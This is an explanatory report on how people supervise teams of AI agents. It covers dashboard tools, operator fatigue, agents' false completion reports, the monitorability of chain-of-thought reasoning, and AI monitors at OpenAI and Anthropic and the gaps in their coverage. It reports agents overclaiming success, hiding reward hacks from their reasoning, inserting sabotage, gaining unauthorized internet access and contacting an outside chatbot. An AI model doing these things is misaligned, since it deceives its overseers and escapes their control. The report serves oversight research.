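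The researchers built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to help with these problems. Before the work starts, an AI model looks for tasks that depend on one another or would change the same file, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. While the agents work, the tool saves their conversations and writes short summaries. A dashboard shows each task as a card, which blinks if the agent has a question, hits an error or has been inactive for a long time. When an agent reports that it has finished, the developer must confirm this before the task moves to the "done" column.

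In August 2026, 16 other developers at the company tried ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small web applications for 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without it, and had six programming tasks, or tickets, to complete for each application. They could use GitHub Copilot in both conditions, and half used ParallelPilot first.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
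| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |

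The developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. The number of agents rose by about one, perhaps partly because the tool's default plan uses three. The developers said they would be comfortable supervising four agents with the tool in future, compared with 2.56 without it. Nearly all of them were fairly new to this way of working, so more experienced people might start from a higher number.

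The study provides weaker evidence about quality than about speed. The researchers checked that the developers had implemented the tickets they reported as finished, but nobody had to review the code, and review is often the slow part. Someone who had to check every change would have a longer interaction time and could probably follow fewer agents. Twenty minutes is also too short to test whether people can pick up a task again after a few hours.

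It isn't clear which part of the tool made the difference. Developers who reported the largest improvements in planning and dividing up the work also gained the most tickets per minute. Those who reported larger improvements in monitoring tended to feel more efficient, but not to complete more tickets. These correlations are weak evidence because there were only 16 participants, though they fit the queueing example. A dashboard can help an operator notice requests sooner, while a good plan can prevent some requests and conflicts.

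The developers became much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they did not feel significantly more in control. With only 16 developers, the study could have missed a modest improvement in their sense of control. The gap between the two results is still large, and the developers' comments help to explain it. The dashboard showed them that an agent was stuck, but they still had to read its work to decide what to do. When asked which condition made the results easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

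With the tool, the developers could run more agents but knew less about each one, because some of the chores it removed had been useful. Two developers said that switching between windows normally reminded them what each agent was doing. Another described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation", and a fourth became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

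### Attention and lost practice

The fan-out formula assumes that the operator is as alert in the eighth hour as in the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic. People handle routine decisions quickly and almost automatically, and find it hard to switch to slow, careful thinking mid-task. An operator who has seen forty ordinary results may therefore give the forty-first the same quick look, even if it contains a serious error. Repeated approval requests lead to a related decline in judgement, often called approval fatigue.

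Experienced people develop shortcuts too. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues review, professional developers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, so the operator has little reason to give them up. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

Long neglect times make this problem worse. If an agent can work alone for an hour and each interaction takes 3 minutes, fan-out is 21. But after an hour, the operator may have forgotten the details, and the agent may have made dozens of decisions. If the operator needs 10 minutes to catch up before each 3-minute interaction, fan-out falls to between five and six. An operator who doesn't catch up can run all 21 agents, but has to answer their questions without knowing much about the work.

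Over months, the operator may also lose the skill needed to judge the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less the person in charge practises the task and knows about the system's current state. That person then has to take over in the rare, difficult cases for which they are least prepared. A programmer who supervises a team of agents for a year, for example, writes little code but still has to find the fault that the agents couldn't fix. People who start out as supervisors may never acquire the skill.

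Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is stronger than their evidence supports. Their position paper draws on studies of automation in other fields, developers' accounts of their own experience and early research on chatbots. One study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays, a very different task from supervising agents. None of this evidence compares how well the same operators catch agents' errors when they start and a year later. Bainbridge attributes the loss of skill partly to lack of practice, so an operator who kept doing some of the work by hand would avoid part of that loss.

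Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they will fail to adapt.

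Some argue that better tools are necessary but won't solve the problem, because they can't make up for tired people or a mismatch between a person's skills and the job. The ParallelPilot experiment gives this view some support, since the tool made people more aware of their agents without making them feel much more in control.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads well, the model may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason for companies to check, before training on approvals, how carefully users were reading.

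Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. Operators can take compulsory breaks, work in shifts, swap between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI. The software can ask them to write down their own judgement before it shows the agent's recommendation. It can also measure whether they spend less and less time on each review while approving just as often. Another method is to plant known errors in the agents' output. Missing one is direct evidence that an operator's attention has slipped and that they should take a break or hand over. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse them to rate performance.

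Several of these remedies require a second person, which the operator of a one-person company doesn't have. That operator can't hand over the next shift but can still take breaks, practise without AI and have software plant the errors. All of this takes time away from the agents. In the earlier example, one extra minute of careful checking per interaction would reduce fan-out from five agents to four.

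## Whether agents' reports and reasoning match what they do

An operator with only a few minutes for each agent depends heavily on what the agents write about their own work. The strongest check is to compare an agent's reports and written reasoning with the resulting files, payments, database entries and test results, because the model writes both the reports and the reasoning but can't change a bank's ledger by rewording them.

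### When the evidence disagrees

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, although the database contains no record of this. The agent's reasoning might include a doubt that the message leaves out, such as a note that the payment system never replied and that the refund had probably gone through. Or it might contain the same false belief as the message. An operator who compared the reasoning with the message would then find that they agreed, and might wrongly conclude that the customer had the money.

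*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, calls an agent's success verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. Asking the same model whether it succeeded doesn't count. *MCAIR* (2026) judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether its final report claims it did. The report is false if it claims completion and the agent didn't complete the task. An agent that fails and reports the failure counts as faithful under this definition.

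Evidence from the world can also mislead an operator who checks the wrong part of it. Suppose an agent runs the tests at 10:00, changes the code at 10:20 and reports at 10:30 that all tests pass. The tests did pass, but on an older version of the code. An agent that can edit the tests could also make them easier to pass. The table gives examples of weak and strong checks.

| The agent's report | Evidence that looks sufficient | Stronger evidence |
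|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | A test result in the trace | A fresh run on the final code, with tests the agent can't edit |
| "I sent the refund" | A confirmation message to the customer | An entry in the payment provider's records |
| "I published the page" | A file in the project folder | The page loads on a computer outside the team's system |
| "I reviewed all 15 files" | A list of 15 file names | Tool calls that opened every file, and planted errors that the agent found |

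Agents' claims about what they have read are the hardest to check, because reading changes nothing. An operator can use the trace to prove that an agent never opened a file, but not that it paid attention to the files it did open.

### A database repair that created no tables

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. A developer reported errors caused by missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the developer that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them.

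The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the developer objected. The routine handled the database commands in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment, a note meant for human readers. Every chunk began with one, so the routine discarded all the commands that should have created the tables.

The agent had changed the code, but the change had not fixed the database. It assumed the change would work and reported that it had. Listing the database's tables would have exposed the fault. In a team, another agent might have built on the supposed repair before anyone restarted the server.

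Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a developer challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they classified, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. Others misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't support them or gave a faulty technical explanation. Dealing with a case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of agent time, not counting the time before the developer replied.

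Developers can only challenge claims they doubt, so the researchers also checked a random sample of 435 reports against the traces. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). Unfaithful claims included those that went further than the evidence, some of which may have been true. Because one such claim was enough for a report to count, 37% is not the share of reports that were false.

If five workers each send a report to the lead agent, and each report independently has a 37% chance of containing an unfaithful claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%. The 37% rate comes from developers' conversations with agents, so the rate for reports between agents may differ, and many of the unfaithful claims may be harmless. But a lead agent that passes on its workers' reports without checking them will probably pass on some errors too.

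### Why "done" may not mean done

Agents often stop before they have finished and don't mention it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on review tasks with required files and planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs where they overclaimed than in runs where they opened every file.

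*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports a similar pattern on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in personal apps and a program checks the apps' databases. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. Because this is a share of failures, an agent that seldom fails will seldom make such a claim. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared themselves finished after very little exploration. An operator who checks only the difficult tasks would miss many of these cases.

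An agent may also use "completed" in a narrower sense than the operator expects. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an experiment that changed a task's set-up, including who was responsible for the remaining work, but not how far the task had progressed. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses, and increased in all nine model deployments. The paper cautions that a model may have meant that it had nothing left to do, not that the user's task was finished. This ambiguity is inherent in agent teams because each worker is responsible for only part of the job. An operator can reduce it by asking separately whether an agent's part is finished and whether the whole product works.

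Users notice some of these false reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of delegation failures and found that 10.3% involved an agent misreporting its own actions. One user found that an agent had not made the update it reported to one of 15 files. The file contained a new function, but nothing called it.

### What written reasoning can reveal

By the time an operator checks the results, the agent may already have done damage. Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. It can also help explain why an agent did something, which a bank record or a changed file often can't.

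An agent's written reasoning is worth taking seriously because a conventional language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. To solve a longer problem, it writes down intermediate results and uses them in later steps, much as a person does long division on paper. If a plan is too complex for the model to work out in one pass, it has to work some of it out in the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore called written reasoning a unique but possibly fragile opportunity to detect an intent to misbehave, though they warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

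Text that helps a model reach an answer doesn't have to describe how the model reached it, however. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which readable reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer first and writes a plausible justification afterwards. Researchers can plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
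- The model uses the text as working space, but the words don't match the computation inside it. Researchers can change or remove parts of the text and see whether performance falls as it should if those steps mattered.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers can reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the original wording carried something that a reader would miss.

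Some reasoning is accurate but incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from what influenced its answer. An operator might learn from the reasoning that an agent compared three suppliers and chose the second, but not that a sentence on that supplier's website swayed the choice.

Many operators don't get the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which examined suppliers' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offered the full text or a model-written summary, but omitted the reasoning by default for some models. A summary is another report, so it can also leave things out.

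### Models that need to write less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines how training and design affect the usefulness of written reasoning for monitoring. The researchers used two indirect measures: how capable a model is when it can't write out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, which is called controllability. A model that does well on both has less need to write down a plan and is better able to leave it out.

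Models became more capable without written reasoning as the perplexity of their base model fell. A base model is a model that has completed the first major stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction generally makes a model more capable, so ordinary progress also reduces the need for models to write out their reasoning.

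draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gathers further evidence for this link. The post urges all leading developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how perplexity relates to their models' time horizon without written reasoning. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long people need for them.

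Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture had the same effect as lower perplexity. One possible example is a looped model, which runs through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. According to Davies and Bearman, the press has reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

Controllability can rise for other reasons, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts, and training on model-generated data. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and that more training after the base stage made them worse at it. Davies and Bearman report that by September, OpenAI rated Astra's control substantially higher than that of two of its predecessors.

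OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control what it writes there may never use this ability to hide anything. The study still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute likewise reports, based on its tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

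Developers can also damage this evidence by training on it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind analysis of a small training run in which the model's reasoning was visible to the scoring system. The researchers looked for reward hacks, solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring system, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

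*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that training a model on its output can change its reasoning even when the reasoning is hidden from the scoring system, because the same model writes both. The paper's experiments concern a different cause of changes in reasoning, scoring rules that reward the wrong thing.

### Messages between agents that people can't read

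Agents' messages can become unreadable even when they are still made of words. A note such as "as in 4, skip auth, B has rest" may be clear to the agent that receives it, but an operator has to find out what 4 and B are. Davies and Bearman cite research in which frontier models departed from standard English in their reasoning. They also describe how an OpenAI report on misaligned agent activity printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the original reasoning of sub-agents (agents working under another agent). They presume that readers would have struggled with the original. Anyone who reads only the interpretation has to trust that it is accurate.

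Under one proposal, developers would publish a legibility score, from 0 for unintelligible text to 4 for text that is easy to follow. A language model would assign the scores after researchers had calibrated it against human ratings. The score measures only readability, so a fluent but false explanation could still get a 4.

Internal numerical states would be even harder to follow. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, and a conventional model must convert the result into a token before it can continue. Some research models skip this step and feed the numbers back into the next round of computation, a method called latent reasoning. Agents could in principle send such numbers to each other, which might be faster and preserve information that a short message loses.

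The trace would then contain arrays of numbers instead of messages. An operator could still see when one agent contacted another and what each did next. But if a worker deleted the wrong folder, the operator couldn't read the exchange to find out whether the lead agent had given a bad instruction or the worker had misunderstood a good one. Other software might be able to translate the numbers, but the operator would have to trust the translation.

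Davies and Bearman, whose paper covers developments up to October 2026, write that nobody has confirmed that a frontier model uses latent reasoning. Widely used agent teams also communicate in text. Claude Code's agents send each other written messages, and Paperclip's agents comment on tasks. Text is the practical choice for Paperclip because it can combine models from competing suppliers, and those models have different internal formats. A developer that runs many copies of its own model could switch from text to an internal format more easily, and outsiders might not notice. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give qualified outsiders access to a model's raw reasoning and to relevant details of its architecture.

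### How far to trust visible reasoning

The case for relying on an agent's written reasoning is that little else reveals its intentions before it acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring reasoning worked better in practical settings than monitoring actions alone, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said monitoring reasoning would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had it been running. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible and informative, although it finds the model harder to monitor than earlier ones.

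Training may also restore some of the reasoning's usefulness for monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful in different ways, and monitoring improved in all three. These were test models, so the result doesn't show that the method can keep up with changes in frontier models.

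In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, which is a reason not to rely on written reasoning to monitor agents. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* argues that this kind of monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now, and that OpenAI has no promising backup. It gives very high odds that written reasoning will stop being adequate for OpenAI's needs within a year. OpenAI's study supports the direction of that forecast but doesn't establish anything as pessimistic. Disclosure alone hasn't stopped the decline. As Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported the changes in Astra but still released the model.

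An operator learns more from a worrying line in an agent's reasoning than from the absence of one. Suppose one solution in ten is a reward hack, honest solutions never mention hacking, and the reasoning omits hacks at the rates Google DeepMind measured. If the reasoning doesn't mention a hack, the probability that the solution is one falls from 10% to 1.2% using the omission rate from the start of the training run, but only to 3.9% using the rate from the end. Clean reasoning is some reassurance, but how much depends on the omission rate, which the operator usually doesn't know and which can change with the next model. It is a poor reason to skip checking the payment records or rerunning the tests.

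## Using AI to read for the operator

An operator who can read only about 3% of what ten agents write can have another model read the rest. This AI monitor reads the agents' traces and sends the operator short summaries, alerts about steps that look harmful, and a queue sorted by urgency. Its account is more independent than an agent's own report because a separate model run writes it. The monitor can still repeat an agent's false claim of success if it doesn't check the claim against the tool results.

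### From a trace to a place in the queue

Suppose an agent on a web shop's team is assigned to delete 12 old test orders and runs a command that also deletes 400 real ones. The software sends the monitor the agent's trace, along with the task and everything the agent read. If the trace is too long for the monitor's context window, the software has to split it or condense the earlier steps, which can hide the mistake. For example, a monitor that receives the command without the task can't detect that the agent was supposed to delete only test orders.

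The monitor's instructions list what to look for, such as lost data, payments nobody asked for or claims contradicted by the tool results. For each step, the monitor returns a score, say from 0 to 100, often with a severity level and a short reason. The software compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 70, a deletion that scores 85 becomes an alert, while a step that scores 60 stays in the log. Developers have to choose the threshold by testing the monitor on cases they have already judged, because a score of 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of harm.

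A useful queue also accounts for possible damage. A 30% chance of losing $10,000 worth of orders is an expected loss of $3,000, so it should rank above a broken link that will almost certainly cost $50. A queue ranked by likelihood alone would put the link first. The software should also merge related alerts, so that forty repetitions of a faulty command reach the operator as one item.

When the monitor raises an alert, the operator receives a line or two about what happened, ideally with the passage that triggered the alert and a link to that step in the trace. *ParallelPilot* recommends pairing an overview with a quick way back to the underlying evidence. The link lets the operator compare the agent's command with its task in a minute, rather than having to trust the monitor or search the trace.

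Summaries carry a different risk from alerts, because a summary doesn't show what the model left out. "Cleaned up test orders, 412 rows removed" would be an accurate summary of the web shop's accident. To notice the problem, an operator would have to remember that there were only 12 test orders.

### Ten harmful steps among 100,000

Even a monitor that is right about 99% of steps can be wrong about nearly all of its alerts, because harmful steps are rare. Suppose agents take 100,000 steps, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

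true alerts = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Only one alert in 112 is about a harmful step. At three minutes each, the alerts take about 50 hours to review, more than a normal working week. At the pace estimated earlier and about 214 tokens per step, ten coding agents working around the clock would take those 100,000 steps in roughly a day and a half, so one person could never catch up with the alerts.

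Raising the threshold shortens the queue but lets more harmful steps through. How many more depends on how well the scores separate harmful steps from harmless ones. The table assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, placed so that one threshold gives the 90% and 1% in the example.

| Harmless steps flagged | Harmful steps caught, out of 10 | False alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
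| 5% | 9.8 | 5,000 | 250 hours |
| 1% | 9.0 | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 100 | 5 hours |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 10 | 44 minutes |

Going from the second row to the third saves 45 hours of review but misses two more harmful steps. Whether that is worth it depends on what the agents can do. If they only edit drafts, 22 hours of review is far too much for each extra catch, but it may be worthwhile if a missed step could wipe out a customer database.

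The operator can set different thresholds for different kinds of steps. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 steps involve payments or deletions, a monitor that flags 5% of the harmless ones among them produces about 100 false alerts, which take about five hours to review. The operator can then set a much stricter threshold for flagging the other 98,000 steps.

A second model can also reread the alerts before a person sees them. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts in the example and discards 95% of the false ones, the operator gets about 58 alerts, eight of them true, and needs three hours to review them. But it can't catch the harmful step that the first model missed.

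Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind on a far larger scale. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that this scan flagged. A person spending three minutes on each would have needed 460,000 hours. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

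A correct alert achieves nothing if the operator dismisses it. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into their code, and 94% failed to notice it. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some explained that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. If the operator in the example dismissed true alerts at the same rate, only four of the nine would lead to any action. The experiment didn't test people who had just worked through a hundred false alarms.

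### How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents

OpenAI uses a monitor to read the traces of coding agents that its staff use. The monitor covered tens of millions of traces in its first five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, which went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

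That is fewer than one such alert per 10,000 traces, or about seven a day, which a small team can review properly. The low number doesn't show whether the agents rarely misbehaved or the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI's better evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. But employees can report only what they notice, so this comparison may leave out the cases that are hardest to detect.

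The time between an alert and a response matters as much as the number of alerts. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but no one stopped the run for another two and a half hours. At the pace estimated earlier, a coding agent could take about 700 steps in that time. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes, because nearly all of the delay came after the person began reviewing the case.

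A monitor also misses any activity that isn't sent to it. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage. That summer, two outside researchers, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organization, spent three weeks examining the system from inside the company. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe their access to the company's code, the monitor's instructions and about a dozen staff.

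Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives METR and Redwood's estimates. For internal agents that used OpenAI's Codex, 99.2% of the traffic was eligible for monitoring, meaning that OpenAI intended it to reach the monitor. But about 10% of this eligible traffic probably went unread between May and July because of a gap in the system. For a broader class of internal agent traffic, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, only 75% to 94% was eligible.

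If harmful steps are as common in the unread 10% as in the rest, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful steps it reads catches only 81% overall. The estimates are uncertain, partly because OpenAI hadn't logged the necessary data, and they describe a system the company was already expanding. OpenAI's staff had found the 10% gap themselves and fixed it during the exercise. The monitor was otherwise fairly reliable technically. It returned errors on fewer than 0.2% of requests and, with minor exceptions, received everything the agent had seen.

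Anthropic also has models read its internal agents' traces after the fact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes this from measures that can block an action, such as classifiers that decide on permission requests. The report also discloses a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR reviewed that report's section on misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and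 were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public one made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They call their review relatively lightweight. They relied on Anthropic's document alone and didn't test the monitors, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Their conclusion still matters to anyone who judges a monitor by its supplier's published figures.

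In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed publishing regular figures on how well it oversees its agents' actions. It also plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### Monitors that translate internal activity

All these monitors read text, and models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. That work includes monitoring a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

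One way to make a model's activations readable is a natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the model. The first copy receives activations, which are lists of numbers from inside the model, and describes them in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

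Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't reward a description for being true or easy to understand, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to find cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without writing this down, and they supported the findings with other methods. An operator could learn in this way that an agent had mistaken a real customer for a test account.

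Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they can flag problems that other monitors would miss. As with any other monitor, though, even a low rate of false alarms can fill the queue.

Most operators can't use these tools themselves, because companies that sell access to a model normally return its text without the activations. Operators who run open models on their own computers have more choice, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished translators for several such models.

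### Checking the monitor

An empty queue is reassuring only if the monitor received the traces and read them correctly, so the operator has to oversee the monitor as well as the agents. The easiest check is to compare the number of traces the agents produced with the number the monitor read. Rein argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display traces as security-critical infrastructure, because people rely on them to notice misbehaviour.

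Anthropic's investigation of its security tests shows why the count of transcripts searched matters. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic says it used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and they missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set, which included a fourth incident, only when they were assembling material for METR.

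Reading errors are harder to find, especially if the monitor and the agents use the same model. If an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction as permission to delete a folder, a monitor built on the same model may misread it the same way and give the deletion a low score. In March 2026, OpenAI's main monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. OpenAI also had other models read each trace, including older ones. Older models may make different mistakes, but they are less able to follow a stronger agent's work.

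The benefit of a second monitor depends on how often it misses the same harmful steps as the first. If each misses 10% of harmful steps and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of them. If they always miss the same steps, the second monitor catches nothing new. An operator who reviews every step that either monitor flags also gets more false alerts. With unrelated mistakes, the 1,000 false alerts in the example become almost 2,000, and the review takes about 100 hours.

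A check that doesn't depend on a model's interpretation can be a better addition. In its wider search, Anthropic first looked for public network and web addresses, which appear in the transcript whether or not the model believed it was in a simulation. The web shop could compare the number of orders before and after a clean-up and raise an alert if more than 12 had disappeared.

People can also read a random sample of the traces that the monitor didn't flag. This works well for common faults, such as summaries that regularly omit failed tests, but poorly for rare ones. In the example, one harmful step remains among about 99,000 unflagged ones. Reading 300 of them would take 15 hours and have a 0.3% chance of finding it. If all 300 were harmless, the operator could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged steps, or nearly a thousand, were harmful. A better sample would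 draw more heavily from steps that scored just below the threshold and from those that could do the most damage.

The operator can measure the monitor's misses more directly by testing it on known cases. These can be traces from past accidents, or from accidents the operator has agents stage in a copy of the system. If the monitor flags 45 of 50, its true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. A handful of cases is much less informative. Anthropic's wide search found all four known incidents again, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen.

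The operator should repeat the test whenever the monitor, its instructions or the agents' model changes. The operator should also replace old cases, because a monitor can become very good at recognizing past accidents while still missing new kinds. If some staged cases go through the normal queue unlabeled, they also serve as the attention check that Mitchell and colleagues propose for operators.

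## Faults that arise between agents

A monitor that reads each agent's trace separately can miss a fault that is visible only by comparing traces. One agent may do correct work with a wrong number it received from another. A different agent may notice a problem but leave it alone because it is outside its task. In both cases, each trace looks reasonable even though the team fails.

### How a team can sell a lamp at a loss

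Suppose a web shop's operator asks a team of AI agents to put a new lamp on sale at a 25% margin. The supplier now charges $26 per lamp, but the research agent finds only last year's price list, which gives $18. Four agents then handle the $18 figure in turn.

| Agent | What it does | What the operator could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Notes "$18, last year's list", but tells the pricing agent only "unit cost: $18" | The message leaves out a doubt that is in the notes |
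| Pricing | Sets the price at $24, which is correct for a cost of $18 | The cost has no link to a price list or invoice |
| Page writing | Publishes the page and comments that an email from the supplier mentions a higher cost | No agent has a task to look into the comment |
| Checking | Confirms that the page shows $24 and reports "price verified" | The check compares one agent's figure with another's, not with the supplier's |

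The lead agent reports that the lamp is on sale at a verified price, but the shop loses $2 on each one sold. The pricing agent's arithmetic is correct, so a monitor that reads only that agent's trace would find no error to flag. The figure also looks more reliable after several agents have used it, although it is still based on one outdated list.

An operator could first have caught the error by comparing the research agent's notes with its message, but few operators have time to do that for every handoff. The page-writing agent's comment was easier to catch because software can list reported problems that have no task attached.

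Real teams lose information in similar ways. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but a later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability because later agents never checked whether earlier ones had found substantive evidence.

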